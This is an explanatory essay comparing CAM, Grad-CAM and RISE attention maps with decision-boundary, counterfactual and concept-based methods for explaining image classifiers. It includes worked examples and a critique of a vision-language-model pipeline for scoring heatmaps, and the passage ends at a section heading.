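# What CAM and RISE attention maps leave out when explaining vision models, compared with decision-boundary, counterfactual and concept methods

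## Attention maps, decision boundaries and what each kind of explanation answers

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label, or class, from a fixed list. The list might hold a thousand everyday objects, or only "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn millions of numerical parameters from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a person. Explanation methods try to show part of how a classifier arrives at its label.

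The most familiar explanation of an image classifier is the attention map, a heatmap that shows which regions of an image supported the score of a given class. Much of the literature calls it a saliency map. It differs from the attention weights that a transformer, a type of neural network, computes as it runs. Class activation mapping (CAM) and methods derived from it build an attention map from the network's internal responses. Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation (RISE) doesn't use those responses. It hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

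Some explanation tools rely on attention maps alone. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) describe one in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*. Their pipeline blacks out the parts of an image with low values on the attention map, then passes the rest to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. This model returns a written assessment and a score. They acknowledge that the pipeline uses CAM-based methods and RISE but not "methods like finding the decision boundary". The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier is tied between two classes, and an explanation built on it answers a different question from a heatmap.

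### From pixels to a winning class

A classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Grad-CAM and its predecessor, CAM, were designed for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass these numbers through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer contains a set of filters, small patterns of weights that slide across the layer's input and respond strongly wherever the input matches them. The grid of responses from one filter is called a feature map.

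Filters in the early layers tend to respond to simple patterns such as edges, and those in the last layers to larger structures such as parts of objects. The feature maps also become coarser in later layers. In VGG-16, a widely used CNN, the feature maps of the last convolutional layer measure 14 by 14, so each cell lines up with a block of 16 by 16 pixels in the original image, although its value depends on a larger area around that block.

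The final layers convert the feature maps into class scores, one number for each class, also known as logits. The class with the highest score wins. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For a class $c$ with score $S_c$, the probability is

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 4 for "husky", 2 for "shih-tzu" and 1 for "cat". Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 84.4, 11.4 and 4.2 per cent. Scores of 14, 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A class's score can therefore rise without increasing its probability if the other scores rise by the same amount.

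A score can also fall without any change of label. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, count a visual cue as evidence for a class if removing the cue lowers the score of that class:

$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})$$

Here $z_c(x)$ is the score of the winning class on the original image, and $z_c(x^{\setminus q})$ is the score of the same class after the cue $q$ is removed. If removing the snow from the background lowers the husky score from 4 to 3, the snow counts as evidence for "husky", with an effect of 1. The model still labels the photograph a husky, because the runner-up class scores only 2. An explanation may therefore show what supported the score without showing what decided the label, or the reverse.

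### CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM for networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, such a network applies global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to a single number by averaging over all its cells. Each class score is then a weighted sum of those numbers. Let $a_k(u)$ be the response of feature map $k$ in cell $u$ of the grid, and let $w_k^c$ be the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out the constant by which an average divides, as Zhou and colleagues do, the class score is

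$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_u a_k(u) = \sum_u \sum_k w_k^c\, a_k(u)$$

The second form merely changes the order of addition, but the change is what makes the method work. The score is now a sum over positions, and the contribution of each position is the value of the class activation map there:

$$M_c(u) = \sum_k w_k^c\, a_k(u)$$

The values of the map add up to the class score (Zhou and colleagues set the constant offset, or bias, of each class to zero), so for this kind of network the map divides the score exactly among the cells of the last layer. The remaining step is to enlarge the coarse grid to the size of the image and overlay it.

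The weights differ between classes, so CAM produces a different map for each class from the same image. On a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" was strong over the round upper part, and the map for "palace" was strong over the flat lower part. CAM requires a particular architecture, so to apply it to standard networks, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the final layers, add global average pooling and retrain. This reduced classification performance by 1 to 2 per cent in most cases.

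### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works with any ordinary CNN, without the special final layers that CAM requires. CAM's weights $w_k^c$ exist only in networks with those layers, so Grad-CAM uses weights computed from gradients instead. The gradient of a class score with respect to one cell of a feature map measures how fast the score would rise if the response in that cell rose slightly.

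Let $A^k$ be the feature maps of the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, let $A^k(u)$ be the response of map $k$ in cell $u$, and let $y^c$ be the class score before softmax. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over all $Z$ cells of each map, which gives the map a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_u \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k(u)}$$

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and sets every negative value to zero. The function that does the last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

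$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because they want only the features with a positive influence on the class in question, and they expect negative cells to belong to other classes in the image. Without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well. They also show that CAM is a special case of Grad-CAM. In a network with CAM's ending, the gradient is the same in every cell of map $k$ and is proportional to $w_k^c$, so averaging it gives CAM's weight, up to a constant factor.

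For other networks the weight is an approximation that treats everything between the chosen layer and the class score as linear near this one image. The averaging also discards information about where in a feature map the gradient was large, which HiResCAM and other corrected variants try to keep.

This example of the arithmetic uses a layer with two feature maps, each on a 2 by 2 grid, and the class "husky".

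| Cell | Map 1 | Gradient, map 1 | Map 2 | Gradient, map 2 | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.6 | 4 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weight of each map is the average of its gradients, which is 0.5 for map 1 and −0.25 for map 2. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 0 = 2 in the top left cell and 0.5 × 0 − 0.25 × 4 = −1 in the bottom left. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the finished map has a strong value at the top left, a weak one at the top right, and zeros in both lower cells. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, it would show a warm patch in one corner. The two lower cells look the same, although the bottom left one counted against "husky" and the other was neutral.

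Grad-CAM takes little compute because it needs one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass. It works for any output with a gradient, such as a class score or a word in a generated caption.

Most later methods keep the general form of the calculation. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on CAM-based methods and found that most differ in how they set the weights, which layer they take the feature maps from, and how they evaluate the result. Score-CAM, for example, uses no gradients. It masks the input image with each feature map and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight. Ablation-CAM removes feature maps and measures the effect. LayerCAM uses the positive gradients at individual positions, so it can draw finer detail from earlier layers. Transformers require more adjustment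 because they cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector, or token, instead of using convolutional feature maps. CAM-style methods must therefore choose among several of a transformer's internal quantities, such as attention weights or the links between the class token and the patches.

### RISE

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) treats the classifier as a black box and needs no access to its feature maps, weights or gradients. The method only feeds images into the model and reads the output for one class, which is a probability in the paper's experiments, so it can in principle be applied to any architecture.

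The idea is to ask how high the output tends to be when a particular pixel is visible. Let $I$ be the image and let $M$ be a random mask of the same size, with a 1 wherever a pixel stays visible and a 0 wherever it turns black. Multiplying the two pixel by pixel gives the masked image $I \odot M$, and $f(I \odot M)$ is the model's output on it. The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the expected output, given that the pixel is visible:

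$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right]$$

To calculate this value exactly, one would have to run the model on every possible mask. RISE estimates it from a random sample. Only masks that leave the pixel visible contribute to the expectation, so the whole map amounts to a sum of the masks, each weighted by the output that it produced. With $N$ sampled masks, the estimate is

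$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{r_1 M_1(\lambda) + r_2 M_2(\lambda) + \dots + r_N M_N(\lambda)}{pN}$$

Here $r_i$ is the model's output on the image under mask $M_i$, and $p$ is the probability that a pixel is visible, so each pixel is visible in $pN$ masks on average.

Masks that hide each pixel independently would cover the image in speckle, and slight changes to pixel values can sharply change a classifier's output for reasons that have little to do with the picture's content. There would also be far too many masks to sample, because an image of 224 by 224 pixels has $2^{50176}$ of them. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore build each mask from a much smaller grid, in three steps.

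1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability. There are $2^{49}$ such grids, or about 560 trillion.
2. Enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring cells smoothly. Each cell grows to 32 by 32 pixels, and the enlarged mask measures 256 by 256, one cell more than the image in each direction. Its values now range from 0 to 1, so that it dims some pixels without hiding them fully, and it has no sharp edges that the classifier might mistake for an object.
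3. Cut a window of 224 by 224 pixels out of the enlarged mask, at a random offset of up to 32 pixels across and 32 down. Without this shift, the cells would fall on the same parts of the image every time.

The following example leaves out the smoothing and the shift. It uses a four-cell image and four masks, each of which leaves two cells visible. The last column gives the model's probability of "husky" for each masked image.

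| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Mask 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Mask 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Mask 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| RISE estimate | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |

Each cell is visible with probability 0.5 and there are four masks, so the divisor is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The top left cell appears in masks 1 and 2, so its estimate is (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8. The bottom right cell appears in masks 3 and 4, so its estimate is (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2.

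A cell that made no difference to the model would receive roughly 0.5, the average output over all four masks, so the bottom right cell's value of 0.2 does not mean that it slightly supported "husky". The values of a RISE map are therefore informative relative to one another but, unlike those of a CAM map, have no natural zero.

The example is also simpler than practice because each cell appears in exactly two masks. In a random sample, some pixels are visible more often than others. The formula divides by the expected number of appearances, so a pixel that appears more often than expected gets an inflated estimate. Using more masks reduces this noise. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, another standard CNN. Each mask requires its own pass through the network, and they note that the method is computationally heavy and that its maps are sometimes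 still noisy.

### The decision boundary and the margin

The decision boundary of a classifier is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. The margin of an image is its distance to the nearest point of that set. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) writes the margin as $d(x) = \min \|\delta\|$ such that $x + \delta$ lies in $\mathcal{D}$, where $\delta$ is a change to the image $x$ and $\mathcal{D}$ is the boundary. Length is usually measured as straight-line distance over all pixel values. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) draws two-dimensional pictures of these boundaries for trained networks. Such a picture might be a sheet of paper with a photograph of a dog at its centre. A step to the right adds a little of one fixed pattern of pixel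 changes to the photograph, and a step upwards adds a little of another. Every point on the sheet is then an image, coloured by the class that scores highest there. The dog's colour surrounds the centre, the colour for "deer" begins some way to the right, and the colour for "horse" begins further up. The decision boundary is where the colours meet. If one of the two patterns points along the shortest way out of the dog region, the margin is the distance from the centre to the nearest edge of that region. The sheet is a slice through a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixel values, and distances on the sheet equal distances in that space.

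Some papers define a separate boundary for each pair of classes, including *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* and *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018). *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* defines the distance to such a boundary as the smallest displacement that makes the two scores equal. With three or more classes, two can tie while another scores higher than both, and crossing the pair's boundary at such a point does not change the label. Requiring the tie to be for the highest score excludes these cases.

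The margin also differs from the gap between the two highest scores. In the earlier example, "husky" led "shih-tzu" by 4 to 2. If one unit of change in the right direction lowers the husky score by 1 and raises the shih-tzu score by 1, the two classes tie after one unit. If the same change moves each score by only 0.1, they tie after ten units. The gap is 2 in both cases, but the margin is ten times larger in the second. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) distinguishes margins measured in the input space, in the output space and in the internal representation of a hidden layer. The exact input-space margin of a deep network is generally infeasible to compute, so practical methods return an upper bound.

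### The question behind the explanation

A class score belongs to one class, whereas a boundary always lies between two, so explanations based on them can answer different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) separates pointwise explanations, which answer questions like "why husky?", from contrastive ones, which answer "why husky and not shih-tzu?", and classifies Grad-CAM as pointwise. It also separates explanations by how broad the class is, since "why husky?" and "why dog?" may call for different evidence. For example, fur texture might help to tell a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat.

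Grad-CAM takes the gradient of a single class score, so a region that raised the scores of all dog breeds equally would still appear on the map for "husky". When RISE uses a class probability, a region that raised every class score by the same amount would get no special weight, because the probability would not change. But that probability depends on all the other classes together, so the map does not show which of them a region helped distinguish from the husky. Some attention maps do compare a class with a specific alternative. Finer-CAM, one of the variants in the review by Eshghi and colleagues, explains why a class scores higher than a similar reference class.

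Surveys divide explanation methods differently. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) lists four families: attribution methods (which include attention maps), concept-based explanations, visual counterfactuals and natural-language justifications. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) matches each of three families to a question. Saliency maps answer "where does the model look?", models built around human-defined concepts answer "what is the model thinking?", and prototype methods, which compare an image with typical cases learned from the data, answer "what case does this data resemble?". "Look" and "thinking" are figurative, since a CNN processes every part of the image and an attention map marks the parts that mattered to its output.

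Neither list has a separate category for boundary finding. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) treats it as a distinct line of work, based on the idea that locating the boundary helps to establish each feature's role. Counterfactual explanation is closely related. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) write in *Looking in the Mirror* that it aims to reveal how minimal changes to an input lead to a different decision. Both approaches involve crossing the boundary, but a counterfactual image must also be realistic. The smallest change that crosses the boundary often produces an adversarial example, an image that is classified differently even though people barely notice the change. Concept-based methods such as TCAV, which tests a model's sensitivity to a property that the user supplies, use named concepts instead of image regions or distances to the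 boundary.

| Family | Question | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | Where? | A heatmap of the regions that supported a class score |
| Boundary finding | How close, and in which direction? | The distance to the nearest tie between classes, and the change that leads there |
| Counterfactual images | What would have to differ? | A realistic, minimally changed version of the image that the model classifies differently |
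| Concepts and examples | What property, or like what? | Named properties on which the model relies, or known images that the input resembles |

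## The case for explaining a model by where it attends

Attention maps are practical because they require very little. To make a Grad-CAM map, a developer needs only a trained network, an image and the name of a class. TCAV also requires a list of concepts and example pictures of each, and many counterfactual methods require training an image generator to produce realistic variants of the photograph. The map lies on top of the image, so a person can read it at a glance.

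This ease of use matters most where the alternatives are hard to apply. In computational pathology, classifiers work on scanned microscope slides that can contain billions of pixels. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 studies for *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. They note that concept-based methods need experts to label the concepts, and that experts often disagree about the labels. Realistic counterfactual images are hard to make because the altered tissue must still obey biological constraints. Innani and colleagues recommend CAM and Grad-CAM for a first check. A heatmap can quickly show whether a classifier responds to tumour tissue or to a pen mark, a fold in the tissue or a trace of the scanner. Eshghi and colleagues likewise describe Grad-CAM-style methods as the fastest and most convenient first-line diagnostic tools.

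RISE is much slower than Grad-CAM, but it doesn't need access to the model's weights or gradients. A hospital that buys a classifier from a vendor may have neither, but it can still hide parts of an image and record how the output changes. RISE also works for models that are not classifiers. Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to a captioning model by replacing the class probability with the probability of the next word, and obtained separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" from one street scene.

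### The model's own evidence

Petsiuk and colleagues also argue that an attention map should show the evidence the model used, even where a person would have used something else. Their first example is a photograph of several sheep in which a ResNet-50 model also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" was strongest on a black sheep, while the white sheep supported "sheep". In a second photograph, of two birds, the same model gave "bird" a probability of 100 per cent and "person" 39 per cent. Most of the evidence for "person" came from the bird on the left.

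The map is useful because it highlights a sheep as evidence for a cow, which no human annotator would do. This gives a developer a specific error to investigate instead of just a puzzling output. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. The map prompted this hypothesis, but it shows only where the confusion lies, not whether the animal's colour, its shape or something else led the network to mistake it for a cow.

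The same principle affects how researchers should evaluate a map. A common test compares the highlighted region with a box a person has drawn around the object. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a map that highlights the road is right about the classifier but scores badly against a box around the car. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore proposed deletion and insertion tests, which remove or add pixels in order of importance and track the class probability. RISE did better than Grad-CAM on both tests, for both networks they tried.

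The argument for attention maps depends on a distinction between faithfulness, how well an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility, how right it looks to a person. In this example, a map that highlights the road is faithful but implausible. If a map is unfaithful, the argument for it fails, however sensible the map looks.

### Current use and the checks that reviewers want

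CAM-based methods are common in medical imaging. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) found that Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of the 76 uses of explanation methods across 61 studies. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026) found CAM-based methods in 21 of 32 studies. Of the 127 studies covered by *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (2026), 47 used an explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM.

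*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found explanation methods in only 40 of 213 studies, with Grad-CAM among the most common. Bhati and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's popularity to its simple implementation, compatibility with CNNs and broad software support. These are good reasons to try Grad-CAM first, but they are not evidence that its maps are faithful.

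Few of the studies tested that. Of the 61 dental studies, 56 checked whether the highlighted region was in the right place or anatomically plausible, usually by eye. Al-Hammad and colleagues report that none tested faithfulness. Only four of the 32 studies of 3D imaging measured the quality of their maps quantitatively.

Coarse maps also limit what a visual check can establish. Bhati and colleagues give the example of a scan with 128 voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, along each side. If a network halves the resolution four times, its last feature maps have 8 cells along each side, so each cell covers 4,096 voxels, or about 4.1 cubic centimetres of tissue at one-millimetre resolution. Enlarging the map makes it look smooth but can't restore the lost detail, so a small lesion may disappear inside a single cell.

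Innani and colleagues want researchers to go beyond plausible heatmaps by altering the highlighted region and measuring whether the prediction changes, checking the model against clinically defined concepts, and repeating the analysis on data from other hospitals and scanners. They recommend reporting at least one gradient-based method alongside one that perturbs the image, and describing where the two disagree. They also recommend blurring a region or filling it with neighbouring tissue rather than blacking it out, because a solid patch creates an artefact that no real slide contains. Their advice supports RISE's approach of perturbing the image but not its standard black masks, at least for pathology.

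Eshghi and colleagues propose a short evaluation card for every CAM study. The card would list the model and layer, the output the map explains, the normalisation and threshold, the number of passes through the network, any outside segmentation tools, and the metrics. They also warn against treating a map's overlap with an object as proof that the map is faithful.

Even with all these checks, a map would answer only some of a clinician's questions. Innani and colleagues recommend attention maps for the question "Where did the model focus?" but not for "What flips the prediction?" For the second question, they suggest counterfactuals, comparisons with typical cases, and scores that measure how far an image lies from known examples.

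### From a heatmap to a written verdict

An attention map explains one prediction. To learn how a classifier behaves in general, someone has to inspect many maps, which takes time and some expertise. An earlier tool, LangXAI, used a vision-language model to describe each map, but a developer still had to read and summarise the descriptions. The pipeline that Nguyen and colleagues published in August 2025 also automates the summary.

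The pipeline first runs the classifier on an image and computes an attention map, with values $v_{xy}$ between 0 and 1. It then converts the map into a soft mask with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

$$M_{xy} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\alpha(\beta - v_{xy})\right)}$$

The masked image is the product of each pixel and its mask value, $A_{xy} = I_{xy} M_{xy}$. The parameter $\beta$ sets the map value at which a pixel keeps half its brightness, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the mask changes around that value. In the main setting, $\alpha$ is 25 and $\beta$ is 0.4, so a pixel with a map value of 0.5 keeps 92 per cent of its brightness and one with a value of 0.3 keeps 8 per cent. If $\beta$ rises to 0.6, the pixel with a value of 0.5 also keeps only 8 per cent.

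Nguyen and colleagues prefer this mask to a coloured overlay because colours can cover details that the vision-language model needs to recognise the object. But in the main setting, pixels with map values of 0.6 and 1.0 both keep more than 99 per cent of their brightness, so the masked image no longer shows which mattered more.

The vision-language model receives the masked image and the classifier's predicted label. It describes what is visible, judges whether the visible part fits the label, suggests reasons for the pattern, and gives a score from 0 to 5. It has no access to the classifier, so it guesses the reasons from the image and label.

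To summarise a whole dataset, the pipeline sorts predictions into four groups by whether their scores are high or low, relative to a chosen threshold, and whether they are correct. Nguyen and colleagues name the groups as follows.

| | High attention score | Low attention score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | Correct | Misunderstood object |
| Wrong prediction | Attend to wrong object | Lack of understanding |

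A wrong prediction can get a high score because the visible region has to fit the predicted label, whether or not that label is correct. Suppose a photograph's true label is "dog", but a cat sits beside the dog. If the classifier predicts "cat" and the map highlights the cat, the image belongs in the "attend to wrong object" cell.

The scores are not enough to justify the names. "Misunderstood object" implies that the classifier has learned the wrong appearance for a class, but a low score could equally mean that the map marked the wrong region or that the vision-language model failed to recognise what it was shown.

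Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and colleagues (2024) had already built a similar matrix in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, with people as the judges. Two radiologists examined chest X-rays together with a classifier's diagnosis and a Grad-CAM explanation, and recorded whether they agreed with the result. One accepted 21 of 80 cases and the other 14 of 78. The paper concludes that neither trusted the system. But by its counts, 14 of the first radiologist's 21 accepted cases and 13 of the second's 14 were wrong predictions. This may mean little with only two participants, but it is a reason not to assume that a prediction is correct because an expert approved it and its heatmap.

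### Agreement with human scores

Nguyen and colleagues first tested whether vision-language models score maps as people do. They collected 200 images, produced Grad-CAM maps for two classifiers (ResNet18 and MaxViT), scored the maps themselves and averaged their scores. They then compared these averages with the scores from two vision-language models using the Pearson correlation, where 1 means perfect linear agreement and 0 means none. They also read the models' written output and recorded how much of it was acceptable.

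| Vision-language model | Input | Correlation with human scores | Acceptable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Masked image | 0.54 | 85.58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Heatmap overlay | 0.53 | 75.62% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | Masked image | 0.50 | 79.41% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | Heatmap overlay | 0.41 | 54.22% |

The average correlation between the human annotators was 0.71, so the models agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. Masking clearly helped Gemini-1.5-flash. For GPT-4o-mini it improved the text but hardly changed the scores.

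The choice of mask also had a large effect. With $\beta$ at 0.6 or 0.7, the correlation for Gemini-1.5-flash rose from 0.50 to 0.64 or 0.63. Shortening or extending the prompt raised it only to 0.52 or 0.53. Nguyen and colleagues compared the settings on the same images that produced the higher figures, so those figures may be somewhat optimistic for new images.

Three established measures of how a classifier's output changes when parts of an image are removed agreed less well with the human scores. Agreement was 0.35 for deletion and insertion, and 0.33 and 0.16 for the other two. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because a vision-language model can judge whether a region contains the right object and the older measures cannot.

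Caution is also needed because the older measures have a different purpose. If a classifier relies on the road to recognise a car, a map that highlights the road scores well on a deletion test, but a person checking for the car marks it down. A weak correlation with human scores is therefore no evidence against the deletion test. A newer vision-language model that matched human scores perfectly would make the pipeline better at reproducing human opinions about where the map should fall, but the pipeline would still not test faithfulness.

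### The red-dot experiment

The more demanding test was whether the pipeline could detect a flawed model. Nguyen and colleagues trained 31 models to tell cats from dogs. Some learned from ordinary photographs, and the others from a set in which every cat photograph had a red dot in the top right. A model trained on the second set could learn to recognise the dot instead of the cat. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task, is called a shortcut.

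They then ran the pipeline on 20 training images for each model and calculated the percentage flagged for a wrong prediction or a low attention score. The correlation between this percentage and the type of training was −0.70. The sign depends on how they coded the two types. If ordinary training counts as 1 and biased training as 0, the negative correlation means that the biased models had more flagged images. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the result this way, and the group averages support this reading.

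| Training | Correct, high score | Correct, low score | Wrong, high score | Wrong, low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0% |
| With red dot | 50.5% | 47.1% | 2.4% | 0% |

The ordinary models were right on every image and the biased ones on 97.6 per cent, so accuracy would barely have separated the groups. Their attention scores differed much more. This is evidence for the defenders' claim that a map can reveal a problem that accuracy does not show.

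The result is weaker evidence that the pipeline can diagnose a single model. On 20 images, the averages amount to about six flagged images for an ordinary model and ten for a biased one. A developer who found eight would not know which kind of model they had. The pipeline also regularly flags images for ordinary models, where nobody has planted a shortcut.

The experiment also suits an attention map unusually well because the red dot occupies a small, fixed place near the edge of the photograph, usually away from the animal. A map that highlights the dot leaves a dark picture with a bright corner, and the vision-language model can easily recognize that it doesn't show a cat. Other shortcuts, such as a slight yellow tint across all the cat photographs, have no such location. A classifier could use the tint while the map still highlighted the cat, and nothing in the map would then lead the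 pipeline to lower the score.

### What the attention score rewards

Under the scoring instructions, a score of 5 requires the model to capture the entire object without distraction from the background, and a score of 2 means that it captured only a small part. But a classifier may need only a small part. If it recognises a husky by its face, a faithful map will highlight the face and not the body. That map would score lower than one that spread evenly over the whole dog.

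This may help to explain some of the pipeline's results on other models. Nguyen and colleagues compared four classifiers with four segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of the whole image. The segmentation models had average attention scores between 3.52 and 3.98, and the classifiers between 3.00 and 3.45. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that segmentation models have stronger attention mechanisms, but these models are also trained to mark the full extent of an object, which is what earns a high score under the scoring instructions.

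The more accurate classifiers did not always have higher attention scores. ConvNeXt-tiny classified 95.5 per cent of the images correctly but had the lowest average attention score, 3.00, while ResNet18 classified only 69.5 per cent correctly and had the highest, 3.45. ConvNeXt-tiny may have relied more on the background, or it may have identified each object from a smaller part of it. Grad-CAM may also have produced less accurate maps for its architecture. The attention score doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

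Petsiuk and colleagues argue that a map should show the model's own evidence, including evidence that a person would reject. The pipeline treats such evidence as a sign of a faulty model, which is reasonable if the map is faithful. But it never tests whether the map is faithful by changing the image and running the classifier again. It therefore rewards plausibility, because an unfaithful map still earns a high score if it happens to land on the object.

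Nguyen and colleagues advise using the pipeline only as a supporting tool, with a researcher making the final decision. They concede that it relies on CAM-based methods and RISE and leaves out boundary finding, but they do not specify which boundary method they mean. Elsewhere they list "decision boundary visualization" among techniques that take time and expertise. That suggests two-dimensional pictures of the boundary, but they could also mean a search for the margin.

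## The case for finding the decision boundary

Either kind of boundary method would supply information that the pipeline's heatmaps lack. A classifier's label depends only on which side of the decision boundary an image lies, so anyone who asks why a scan was labelled "pneumonia" is asking what put it on that side. On this view, an explanation should report how near the boundary is and in which direction. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, argue for this position from the simplest case, a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. Its boundary is flat, and they hold that only the boundary's normal, the vector perpendicular to it, faithfully explains the classifier's decisions. Moving in other directions can also raise the score, but part of any such movement runs parallel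 to the boundary and has no effect on the label.

### Three classifiers with one heatmap

Suppose a network with CAM's ending has two feature maps, whose averages for a certain photograph are 2 and 1. The weights for "husky" are 3 and 4, and the network adds a bias $b$, a constant that is the same for every image. The score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 + $b$, or 10 + $b$, and the network answers "husky" whenever the score is above 0. For a linear score, the distance to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector:

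$$d = \frac{|S|}{\|w\|} = \frac{|10 + b|}{\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2}} = \frac{|10 + b|}{5}$$

Three networks that differ only in their bias give these results for the same photograph.

| Bias | Score | Label | Distance to the boundary | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 | Husky | 1.0 | (1.4, 0.2) |
| −9 | 1 | Husky | 0.2 | (1.88, 0.84) |
| −11 | −1 | Not husky | 0.2 | (2.12, 1.16) |

The first network's answer would survive a fairly large change in the features. A small change would alter the second network's answer. The third network is the same small distance from the decision boundary but on the other side, so its answer is not "husky".

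The attention maps are identical whether the model predicts "husky" by a wide margin, predicts it by a narrow one or rejects it. If the first feature map has the values 4, 4, 0 and 0 in its four cells and the second has 4, 0, 0 and 0, their averages are 2 and 1. CAM multiplies the maps by their weights and adds them, so its map for "husky" is 28, 12, 0 and 0, whatever the bias. Grad-CAM uses gradients as weights, and adding a constant to a score does not change its gradients. Its map is therefore 7, 3, 0 and 0 in all three cases, the same pattern as CAM's at a quarter of the size.

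In this example, printing the score next to the heatmap would tell the three cases apart, because dividing the score by 5 gives the distance. A defender of attention maps can therefore argue that the score supplies the distance, which a heatmap was never meant to show. In a deep network, however, the slope of the score changes from place to place, so no fixed divisor converts the score to a distance.

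The example also shows that a feature can be "important" in two senses. The first feature contributes 6 of the 10 points and the second contributes 4. But the shortest path to the boundary changes the second feature more, by 0.8 for every 0.6 in the first, because its weight is larger. CAM ranks features by how much they added to this score, while the boundary's normal ranks them by how much changing them would affect it.

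RISE behaves differently depending on whether it records raw scores or probabilities. Suppose that hiding a cell sets its responses to zero, and take the four masks from the earlier RISE example, each of which leaves two cells visible. Before the bias is added, the masked images score 10, 7, 3 and 0, and RISE on these raw scores gives the four cells 8.5, 6.5, 3.5 and 1.5. The bias adds the same constant to each cell's value, so the pattern stays the same. (With random masks, the shift is only approximately constant.) The pattern changes if RISE instead records probabilities, which a sigmoid computes from the masked images' scores, with 0.5 at the boundary.

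| Bias | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| −9 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| −11 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With a bias of −5, the top right cell is only slightly brighter than the bottom left one, which contributes nothing to the score and gets its value from a mask it shares with the top left. With the other two biases, the top right cell almost matches the top left. The position of the boundary therefore affects a RISE map made from probabilities, but readers can't tell from the map how far away the boundary is. Once the map is rescaled for display, the last two rows look nearly alike, even though their labels differ.

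### Searching for a boundary point

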